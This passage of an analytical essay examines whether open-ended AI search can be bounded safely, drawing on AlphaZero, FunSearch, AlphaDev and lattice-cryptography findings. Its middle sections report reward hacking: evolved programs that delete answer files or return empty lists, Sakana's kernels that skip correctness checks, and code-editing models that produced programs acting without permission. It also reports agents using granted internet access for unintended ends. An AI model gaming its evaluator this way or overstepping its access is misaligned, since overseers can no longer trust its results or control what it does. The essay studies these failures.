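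AdA had not run out of tasks. The larger pool held 25 billion of the more than 10<sup>40</sup> tasks that the simulated world allows, or fewer than one in 10<sup>29</sup>. Most of the rest were presumably too similar to tasks AdA had already mastered, or too hard for its network. So the number of candidates in a search space is a poor guide to how long the surprises will last.

A search can level off while many surprises remain in its domain. KataGo had been far stronger than any human for years when another program found the ring attack. Hughes and colleagues cite that research and accept that a system can meet their definition without exploring a whole problem.

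Progress may also continue but require more and more computing power. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes earlier experiments with Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. The strength of AlphaZero-style programs rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so each tenfold increase added the same number of rating points. The rate was the same on boards of different sizes. On any finite board, these gains must end when play becomes perfect.

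### From sorting three numbers to mathematics

The search for the shortest routines that sort three numbers with AlphaDev's basic instructions is exhausted. Ullrich and Hack listed every routine of minimum length, so there are no others left to discover.

Checkers is a less complete case. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The proof covers only some of the roughly 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions in checkers, so it shows how to avoid losing from the start but doesn't give the best move in every position. A program that follows the proof never loses, so it is close to the oracle that Hughes and colleagues imagine. But people can't memorise the proof, so they can still lose to such a program and learn from it.

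Nobody has solved chess or Go, but both games are finite, so they can't meet the novelty condition forever. Suppose an observer stops learning and makes a fixed prediction, so that the prediction has a definite error for each possible product. If there are finitely many possible products, one of the products that appear must have the largest error, and nothing after it can be harder to predict. This argument assumes that the products do not depend on chance. It does not establish whether the novelty would last a month or longer than the human species.

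In mathematics, people can always pose another problem. Finding the largest cap set is a finite task in any one dimension, but there is always a higher dimension. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing also proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable.

An endless supply of theorems does not guarantee an endless supply of interesting ones. For example, a program could keep proving correct sums of larger and larger numbers forever. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics might end up proving obscure theorems.

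### Whether a finite domain can be endless in practice

A finite domain can be so large that its limits make no practical difference. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) counts the continual discovery of useful new forms in a fixed space as "exploratory" open-endedness. The space may contain so many useful forms that evolution could not visit them all within the lifetime of the universe. Go is certainly large enough, but the AdA case suggests that surprises will run out unless the domain also has patterns the observer has yet to learn.

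Computation can supply such patterns even when the rules are as simple as those AlphaZero started with. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that for an observer with limited computing power, computation can create new structure to learn from.

It is harder to say whether Go is still open-ended for human players. Researchers were still finding new attacks on the strongest programs in 2024, eight years after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. But in Beheim's data, the programs' effect on human openings looks like a single burst. Players may have kept learning from the programs about later parts of the game.

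Some researchers would not call Go open-ended however long the surprises lasted. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, distinguish three kinds of novelty according to how much an observer's model of the system has to change:

- Variation fits the existing model, as when a finch's beak becomes longer.
- Innovation adds a new type of thing, such as a new species.
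- Emergence requires a new concept, as when single cells first formed organisms.

They count only innovation and emergence as open-ended. If the model is the rules of Go, every game is variation, but if the model is human Go theory, AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences might count as innovation. The same ambiguity affects Boden's distinction between exploring a space and transforming it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds more strictly that strong open-endedness requires a system to change the rules that determine what it can reach.

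In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much an agent can usefully learn. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts. For each level of reward, they calculate the minimum information about those facts that the agent needs, on average, to choose an action that achieves it. They call a problem open-ended if some agent can keep reaching rewards whose minimum required information grows in proportion to time.

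No bandit problem with a finite number of actions qualifies. With eight actions, three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the best one, so the agent never needs more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The same reasoning gives a limit for Go if a complete strategy counts as one action. A strategy specifies one of at most 362 choices, including a pass, in each of about 2.1 × 10<sup>170</sup> positions, which takes up to 1.8 × 10<sup>171</sup> bits. Go is therefore not open-ended by this definition, but no player or program will ever come near the limit.

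An infinite number of actions isn't enough either. If their rewards are unrelated, an agent that tries one learns nothing about the others, and the useful information grows too slowly. Zhu and Van Roy construct a problem that does qualify, with infinitely many switches that each add an unknown amount to the reward when on. The amount is negative on average, but about one switch in six is worth turning on. The agent may turn on any finite number, so it can always raise its reward by investigating more switches.

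The rules and the reward in this problem never change. Open-ended learning, as Zhu and Van Roy define it, is therefore possible with a fixed objective in a fixed space, as long as the space is infinite and the agent can combine what it learns about different parts of it. Their proofs cover only bandit problems, but mathematics with a proof checker similarly has fixed rules and an infinite space.

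### Objections to relying on an observer

Zhu and Van Roy object that novelty and learnability don't show whether a system is getting better at anything. An agent could keep producing new, instructive strategies without improving its results. AlphaGo's improvement can be measured by whether it wins, but that measure comes from the rules of Go, not from the definition.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, gives some evidence that novelty alone can be a misleading measure of open-endedness. In two versions of the experiment, the agents produced novel texts at a higher rate, but the texts scored only 0.60 and 0.63 for complexity, compared with 0.73 in a version with a modest share of highly novel texts. The study concludes that open-endedness also requires products to last, build on earlier ones and become more complex.

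Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. This looser definition doesn't require learnability, and Hughes and colleagues object that it doesn't clearly exclude television static.

Sheth and colleagues adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition but note that it is subjective. Hughes and colleagues reply that once someone has chosen the observer, anyone can test whether the conditions hold. They suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, but leave this as an open question. Memory is one complication, because someone reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles may forget what a derivative is, and then their earlier reading no longer helps with an article about the chain rule.

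Other researchers doubt that a general measure is the right goal. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham think research should examine what makes a system open-ended, not just try to quantify it, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). They also argue that general measures need to be followed by measures designed for the particular system, according to Channon, Bedau and colleagues in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (2024). Soros, Adams and colleagues find no agreed standard of measurement in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024).

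A definition of open-endedness that depends on the observer is reasonable for asking whether surprises run out, because a computer can exhaust checkers but a person can't. But under such a definition, a system can count as open-ended mainly because its observers know little. So AlphaGo meeting this definition is only weak evidence that it shares the properties, or the risks, of a system that can change its own rules and goals.

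### Inventing a game

Hassabis said in March 2026 that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. No discovery within Go could meet that standard. By comparison, he described move 37 as a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box.

New games are easy to produce but hard to judge for depth. AdA's larger pool of tasks combined 50,000 simulated worlds with 500,000 games that a program had generated from a fixed set of goals and rules. The rules of Go determine who won, but no comparable rule determines whether a game is deep enough to reward centuries of study.

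Cao and Yang call this kind of difficulty the verifier gap. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but slow to apply, as in a drug trial that takes years. In harder cases, people can't judge a new idea until they have used it to ask questions they couldn't ask before.

Cao and Yang give a formal test for a useful new concept. Defining it must take fewer symbols than it saves across a family of problems, and it must make some previously unreachable solutions reachable. A 40-symbol definition that shortens each of ten solutions by six symbols passes the first part, because it saves 60 symbols in total. But the test requires a list of problems, and the inventor of a new game doesn't yet know which problems its players will find.

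## Does confining a search keep its discoveries harmless?

If a confined search can keep surprising people for years, it matters whether the surprises can hurt anyone. Someone who calls such a search harmless could mean any of these things:

- Nothing harmful happens while it runs.
- It finds only the kind of thing its designers wanted.
- Its results have no effect outside the domain.

A search can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, so each needs its own evidence.

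### While the search is running

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself without putting anyone at risk. The board existed only inside a computer, and the program could do nothing except choose legal moves. Each move only changed the computer's record of the board, so even the worst one could only lose a simulated game. AlphaZero therefore did not have to play predictably to be safe. AlphaGo also only chose moves when it played in Seoul, where a person placed its stones on the board.

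The tokamak controller operated real coils, so its unexpected strategy strained a real machine. Confining a search to a simulation doesn't keep it harmless either if its moves can affect something outside the simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs. In one, students' programs for a class played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. An evolved program won games by legally placing a mark extremely far from all the others. Its opponents enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the distant mark, ran out of memory and crashed. This trick would not work in Go, because the board has only 361 points.

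The risk is greater when the candidates are programs, because an evaluator usually has to run them. AlphaDev's programs could do little more than move and compare numbers. Code written by a language model can read files or use the internet, unless developers run it in a sandbox, an environment that blocks such actions.

AI agents can use internet access that developers grant for a good reason for other purposes. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, asked agents to fix real bugs in open-source software and gave them internet access so that they could install the packages they needed. Some agents used it to look up newer versions of the software, in which people had already fixed the bugs. This hurt nobody, but agents could have used the same access to do something more harmful.

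### Loopholes in the evaluator

A search that cannot affect anything outside its simulation may still produce something its designers did not want. One example is an evaluator loophole, a candidate that scores well under the evaluator as written but would not under the evaluator its designers intended.

In another of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, an evolutionary method was used to repair a faulty sorting program. The evaluator checked whether the output was in order. The method found a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In a related experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

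Lehman and colleagues chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often loopholes occur. Loopholes did occur, however, in many kinds of search, including some designed by experts.

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" when they used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. One cause was evaluators that checked a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function x² − x passes, because it is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, but it is −0.25 at x = 0.5. If negative values help the score, the search will tend to find functions that dip below zero between the test points. Another cause was evaluators that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

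A loophole can also mislead a company about its own product. In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. Sakana then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had exploited how the evaluator handled memory, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check.

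Sakana's researchers later found that their benchmark, KernelBench, also had loopholes. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels that exploited the loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast.

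On some of the flawed tasks, the correct outputs were so small that a wrong answer could pass as a rounding error. For example, if an evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.00001 and every correct output is smaller than that, a kernel can pass by skipping the calculation and returning zeros. On other tasks, the correct output hardly changed from one test to the next, so a kernel could pass without using its input properly.

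Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests kernels on varied inputs and measures their speed in several ways. Even with the loopholes closed, their system found real improvements, including kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. They also used language models to spot incorrect kernels. Because the models were right only 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, the researchers used them only to choose which kernels to test on real hardware.

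### How exact checks narrow the gap

These searches had to satisfy the evaluator as people had written it, not the purpose they had in mind. The empty list and AlphaDev's swap move both scored well by skipping work that seemed necessary. People call the swap move a discovery because AlphaDev's routine actually sorts.

An exact check can enforce that difference. An empty list would have failed AlphaDev's tests, and FunSearch's skeleton cannot produce an invalid cap set. These checks cover everything correctness requires, but do not guarantee that a correct result will be useful.

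Exact scores can also make a search harder. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting contacts would have given an exact score, but two cylinders that nearly touched would have scored no better than two that were far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better. But cylinders that nearly touch do not solve the problem, so a search guided by such a score needs an exact check at the end.

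A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Ten days after the proof of that hypothesis appeared, Anthropic published computer-checked results about cryptography. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. If the models made a mistake, a valid proof could prove something slightly different from what the paper claims.

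### The lattice results

The cryptography results also bear on whether a discovery in a formal domain can have effects outside it. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind today's encryption, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method.

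On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal version of Claude had found. Three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. The new attack exploits these patterns, which the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

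The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) comes from a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks before publication. Leaving out less important factors, the panel gives the attack's running time as

n<sup>poly(k) · log n</sup>

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is an expression that grows like a power of k. If k stays fixed, this running time eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential one such as 2<sup>n</sup>. But the attack can still be slower at the sizes people use. To illustrate, the table sets poly(k) to an arbitrary 20 and uses logarithms to base 2. Neither column is the cost of a real attack.

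| Size, n | Steps for an exponential attack | Steps for an attack with the new kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>1,280</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>1,024</sup> | 2<sup>2,000</sup> |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>4,096</sup> | 2<sup>2,880</sup> |
| 16,384 | 2<sup>16,384</sup> | 2<sup>3,920</sup> |

The new kind of growth is an advantage only in the last two rows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase k for more security, so they never reach the sizes where the attack would have an advantage.

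The panel found that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards with the new attack would take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need much less computation and are already impractical. The panel expects researchers to improve the new attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

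On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster.

The attack has therefore not made any deployed system breakable, but it has had effects outside mathematics. Before Anthropic published the papers, rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older and widely used form of encryption. Ryan advised organisations already using the new standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made in rushing to replace keys was a greater risk than the attack. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) similarly warns that weakening the mathematical assumption behind a system does not necessarily break the system.

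A general AI model found these results, not a narrow searcher such as AlphaZero or FunSearch. They are evidence that formal subject matter can have consequences for security, not that narrow searchers make dangerous discoveries. None of the four DeepMind systems found anything comparable. But a program that could only search for faster ways to solve lattice problems could run without harming anyone and still return an attack that would be just as useful to a criminal as one found by a general model.

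### What makes a formal result consequential

Move 37 mattered a great deal to Go players, but systems outside the game, such as those in banks and hospitals, don't depend on the belief that fifth-line shoulder hits are bad. A faulty sorting routine in a standard library, however, could cause errors in many other programs. But AlphaDev's routines affected those programs only after people had tested the routines and added them to the library, and people could still remove them.

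Attacks on encryption can harm people who never chose to use it. These people rely on there being no practical attack, so anyone who learns of one and has the necessary equipment can use it against them. Nobody can withdraw the mathematics once it is public, and replacing the encryption in every affected system can take years. An attack may even expose messages sent before it was discovered. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

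A formal result is therefore most dangerous when important systems depend on it being false, the method works at the sizes those systems use, and their owners cannot replace them quickly. Many systems depend on structured lattices, but the published attack does not work at the sizes they use.

Formal results can also make people safer. The panel takes Anthropic's findings as meaningful evidence for the security of systems based on unstructured lattices, partly because Claude found no better attack on them. Valsorda finds it reassuring that AI companies are examining the new standards and that the lattice attack is the best they have found. How reassuring a failed search is depends on the effort behind it, so the panel asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much work they put in.

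### The weaknesses that companies have not published

Other discoveries appear to be more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics behind the methods, so they were there before anyone noticed them. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies had also concluded on 2 December that AI companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

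The companies and the agencies have not named the affected systems. Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, another widely used basis for encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, but this has not been confirmed. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's expression of confidence seems to concern only the lattice results that Anthropic had published, so it does not settle the matter.

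Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

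Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports the second point and suggests that secrecy may not protect the affected systems for long.

A stricter evaluator would not have removed this danger, because only correct findings are dangerous. Restricting the models' actions during the search would not have removed it either, unless the restrictions had also prevented the discovery. Once researchers have such a result, safety depends on who else learns of it and how soon the owners of vulnerable systems can replace their encryption.

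## Do these cases show that open-ended search can be bounded?

AlphaZero and FunSearch show only that a search with fixed steps and fixed scoring can find things its designers did not foresee. One real discovery is enough to show this, and FunSearch's 512-point cap set is one. Whether the same holds for open-ended search depends on how closely these systems resemble it, and they differ from it in several ways that may have made their limits hinder discovery unusually little.

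### The objective never changed

AlphaZero's objective was always to win, and FunSearch's was always to find larger sets. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but does not choose the products. They warn that even a subtle change to the starting conditions can eventually have effects that nobody can predict.

The best evidence that open-ended search can be bounded comes from Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, in which novelty search worked without rewarding progress towards the goal and still benefited from the maze's outer walls. However, Lehman and Stanley chose the measure of novelty and kept it fixed throughout. A search that kept revising its own criterion for what was interesting would be much less like AlphaZero than novelty search was.

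### The scores were exact and cheap

FunSearch needed about two million programs to complete one of its admissible sets. If the checks had run one at a time and each had taken a day, the search would have lasted more than 5,000 years. Much of what people hope to find through open-ended search, such as new medicines, takes far longer to evaluate than a cap set.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, show what can happen when a score is unreliable. They used several search methods to design programs that call a language model repeatedly and combine its answers to contest mathematics problems. The scores were noisy because the model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so the searches largely selected programs that got lucky. On the next year's contest, the winning programs' accuracy fell by more than 10%, and all of them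 did worse than simply asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

More testing can sometimes make a score more reliable. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising programs more often, even random sampling found one that roughly matched a majority vote over ten answers. A search can also learn more from each check. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that predicts why a change should help and then studies the cases where it failed. The agent used 2,100 calls to a language model to reach a top-ranked result on a benchmark. That total is not directly comparable with FunSearch's because the problems were different. Neither method helps when people cannot agree on what a good result is.

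The evaluator may also explain much of the success attributed to bounded search. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that kept every restriction on which programs a search could build but replaced its scored choices with random ones. The share of collected programs that were more than 70% accurate fell from 45% to 2%, so the restrictions alone achieved little, at least in that system.

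### The limits defined the task

A Go program that could place two stones in one turn would not be better at Go, because it would be playing a different game. The rules of Go therefore rule out nothing that anyone wanted from a Go program, but a safety limit can rule out real successes. For example, a rule that stopped Claude from looking for attacks on lattices would have deprived cryptographers of a true and useful result.

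Some of the limits, however, did narrow the search more than the problem required. Finding cap sets does not require FunSearch's skeleton, and sorting does not require a ban on two comparisons in a row. Both restrictions helped, but researchers chose them to make the search easier, so they unsurprisingly removed mostly worthless candidates. A limit chosen to prevent harm might remove a very different mix of worthless and valuable candidates.

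### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Developers often announce only the problems on which a system succeeded, so it was fair of Davis to ask which other problems the FunSearch team had tried. Any unreported failures don't weaken the counterexample, because a discovery counts however many failures came before it, but they make it hard to estimate how often a bounded search finds anything. The broad tests of AlphaEvolve are better evidence because they include the failures, although people may have picked problems that suited the system.

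Nobody ran an unbounded version of AlphaZero or FunSearch for comparison, so their successes can't show how much more they would have achieved without the limits. The general models that proved famous conjectures in late 2026 had much looser limits, but they were also far more capable than FunSearch's model, Codey, and worked on different problems. The best available substitute is to compare versions of the same system or problem under different limits.

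### Which limits helped and which hurt

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepMind stopped training its Go program on human games | Stronger play and new corner sequences |
| FunSearch's developers removed the skeleton | None of five runs completed the admissible set |
| They narrowed the search to symmetric sets | A better bound on the growth rate |
| Ullrich and Hack added minimum and maximum instructions to the sorting problem | A routine that took about a fifth less time |
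| Gideoni and colleagues allowed a wider class of functions in an analysis problem | A better bound with every search method |
| They capped the size of circles in a packing problem | A worse packing with every search method |

Loosening a limit helped in three of these cases and tightening one helped in another, so neither direction is reliably better. The Go comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of loosening a limit. Human games influenced which moves the program considered but never made any legal move impossible, and DeepMind changed the training method when it stopped using them.

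Gideoni and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments. In the analysis problem, where the goal is to make a bound as small as possible, AlphaEvolve had searched among functions built from four polynomials and reduced the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. Three search methods, including plain random sampling from a language model, then reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the earlier search had, though the rescaling may account for part of the gain.

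The goal of the packing problem is to fit 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Good solutions reach about 2.64. When Gideoni and colleagues capped each radius at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. No method could have reached 2.64 under this cap, because 26 radii of 0.1 add up to only 2.6, even if all the circles fit. The largest circle in a good packing has a radius of about 0.13, so a cap of 0.14 would probably not have lowered the total.

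The same kind of limit can leave a search's best result unchanged or make it much worse, depending on where people set it. In packing problems, people can tell which because they have already seen good packings. The designer of an open-ended search usually can't, since nobody knows what its best results will look like.

Limits that suit one problem can also be wrong for another. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) argues that rewriting one short function, as FunSearch does, is too narrow for algorithms that analyse maps. Improving these algorithms can require changing several stages at once, such as how they start and how they group regions. Gideoni and colleagues describe current systems more generally as having only "a confined form of open-endedness", because human experts usually choose the search space and the scoring, which matter most to the results.

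### A limit that helps and hurts at once

Suppose a search space has 1,000,000 candidates, of which 100 are valuable. A limit removes 90% of the candidates, including half of the valuable ones, leaving 50 valuable candidates among 100,000. A random search now finds a valuable candidate about once in 2,000 tries instead of once in 10,000, but it can never find the 50 that the limit removed.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how long the search runs. If it never checks the same candidate twice, it can expect to find this many valuable ones:

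| Candidates the search can afford to check | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 500,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 |

The limit helps any search that can run fewer than 500,000 checks and hurts any that can run more. A short experiment could therefore make a limit look good even if it would hurt a search that people wanted to run for years.

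Now suppose that 1,000 of the candidates are dangerous and that the limit removes 990 of them. In 10,000 checks, the search would come across about ten dangerous candidates without the limit and about one with it. If it checked everything the limit allows, it would still come across all ten that remain.

Real searches don't pick candidates at random, and some valuable candidates are worth more than others. One of the 50 that the limit removed might be worth more than all the others together, or might have led to many of them.

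### Finding good things without testing bad ones

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for the problem of dangerous candidates, which they call selective discovery. The search must find what people want without ever evaluating anything catastrophic. This is harder than discarding bad results at the end, because a robot controller that wrecks the robot does so as soon as it is tested.

One version would use MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into many categories and keeps the best one in each. The researchers would label some categories desirable and others forbidden. The search would have to find excellent candidates in the desirable ones without finding a high-scoring candidate in the forbidden ones. In a simpler version, a simulated robot would have to discover as many new ways of moving as possible without trying one that makes it hit a wall.

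AlphaZero and FunSearch did not need methods for safe exploration, because even their worst candidates were harmless to test. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and hope that existing methods for safe exploration will carry over to it, but the DeepMind cases provide no evidence on whether they will.

The four systems also don't fit neatly into either side of Ecoffet and colleagues' comparison between a society of free researchers and one under a central agency. People chose the problem, as the agency would, but let the search try any permitted candidate, however strange, as free researchers would. This worked well because strange candidates were harmless. The comparison is mostly about discoveries that become dangerous once people know about them, such as better weapons, and AlphaZero found nothing of that kind in chess.

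Ecoffet and colleagues also give a reason not to want complete control. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but people went on to pursue justice, art and knowledge for their own sake. A designer who had held them to those two goals would have prevented most of what makes human life worthwhile. But the same freedom would let an AI system develop aims that nobody wants. The example shows why the tension is hard to resolve, though it doesn't help determine how much freedom would be safe.

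### Speed, novelty and safety

The trade-off between speed, novelty and safety does not seem as strict as Sheth and colleagues claim when they say that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. AlphaDev had to use registers in a fixed order, which made its search faster and ruled out only programs equivalent to ones it could still find. A limit that removed only duplicates and dangerous candidates would improve speed and safety without reducing novelty. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only when designers can find no more limits of this kind.

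Sheth and colleagues argue for the trade-off but do not measure it. Their main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts and that people can extend with add-on skills. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public collection grew to more than 5,400 skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This fits their view, but they had no slower-growing or less inventive version of OpenClaw for comparison.

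Sheth and colleagues propose, among other measures, keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. In Go, such a limit might forbid any move that a human would play less than once in 1,000 times, which would have ruled out AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo didn't need this limit to be safe, because its moves could affect only the game. Sheth and colleagues also recommend restricting what a system can do in the real world, for example by running it in a sandbox. The DeepMind cases are much better evidence for limits on what a search can affect than for limits on how unusual its results can be.

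Sheth and colleagues think weaker guarantees may be acceptable in games and art, where mistakes do little harm, but they want more careful exploration in areas such as drug discovery and robotics.

### Bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes a more confident case for bounds. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, instead of a single agent with broad aims of its own. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation can make an AI system less dangerous, contrary to the usual worry, if the task has limits in space, time and scope. A car optimised for racing, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers also penalise a system for using resources and for affecting anything outside its task, optimisation should strip out abilities that the task doesn't need.

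AlphaZero is close to an ideal example, since training on chess taught it only chess. Drexler also allows for open-ended learning, and suggests that developers could let a system learn broadly, then extract its skills into compact systems for bounded tasks. FunSearch similarly took a language model trained on a wide range of text and code and used it only to write one function. But this approach bounds the use of what a system has learned, and the open-ended learning still has to happen first.

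*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Codey illustrates the difficulty, because no optimisation had removed its ability to write many kinds of program unrelated to cap sets. The code around it confined it to the cap set problem. Drexler's report partly answers the objection by maintaining that a system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's more recent summary, similarly argues that structured workflows can steer very capable AI without autonomous agents.

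FunSearch is a small working example of such a workflow. It is weak evidence about much more capable models, because Codey only returned text and had no tools or goals of its own that might have made the limits harder to enforce. Drexler also accepts that dividing AI into services would not guarantee good outcomes.

### The nearest experiments

The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each meet only some of the requirements for a direct test. Gideoni and colleagues varied the limits, but they measured scores rather than novelty, and all their searches had fixed objectives.

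Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested different safety rules while language models repeatedly edited programs that must check for permission before acting. The edits were mostly meant to lower the programs' running costs. Under one of the strictest rules, a revised program could replace the current one only if it passed the full set of tests. After 12 rounds of editing under this rule, all the programs were correct, and their average running cost had fallen by more than 43%, excluding the cost of the tests. So a strict safety rule still allowed substantial improvement, although lowering a program's running cost does not necessarily involve a new idea.

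In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a new way for a permission to lapse. Of 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 then acted without permission, although they had passed every earlier test. The original programs, which rechecked permission each time, still worked. AlphaZero's limits were never tested by a change like this, because the rules of chess stayed the same.

*Genesis* (2026) comes closer to a bounded search without a fixed goal. It describes a platform for evolving simulated organisms that have no score to maximise. They survive if they can meet fixed physical constraints, including an energy cost that rises with the length of their genome:

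cost of length = 0.005 × length<sup>1.5</sup>

A genome four times as long requires eight times the resources. The platform's strictest test of open-endedness is whether the organisms' behaviour keeps becoming more complex, and no experiment on the platform has passed it yet. The constraints may be the reason, but a version without them might also fail.

Even without limits, a search may also be narrower than people expect. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), language models modified a program 300 times in a row, with 50 prompts and three starting programs. The typical sequence passed through only about ten different program structures, and most changes were to details.

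### What a direct test would need

Researchers would first need a system that keeps producing new and worthwhile things when they leave it alone. Otherwise they could not tell whether a limit had stifled it. They could then give several versions of the system the same model, starting point and computing power:

- One has no added limits.
- One has a limit that researchers designed to prevent a particular harm.
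- One has a limit that removes the same share of candidates at random.
- One can try anything, but inside a stricter sandbox.

The random limit would separate the effect of a smaller search space from the effect of choosing well what to remove. In the invented example, removing 90% of the candidates at random would leave about 10 valuable ones among 100,000, so the search would still find about one in every 10,000 tries. If the designed limit led to valuable candidates more often than that, the researchers would know that it had removed a larger share of the worthless candidates than of the valuable ones.

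Researchers should use a harmless stand-in for real harm, such as a simulated robot hitting a wall, so that they can safely run the version of the search without limits. They should count every collision during the search, not just those in the final results. To see whether the limits still work in unfamiliar conditions, they could change the environment partway through, as Zhang and colleagues did. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest testing the results in a second simulation with different physics, as a substitute for the real world.

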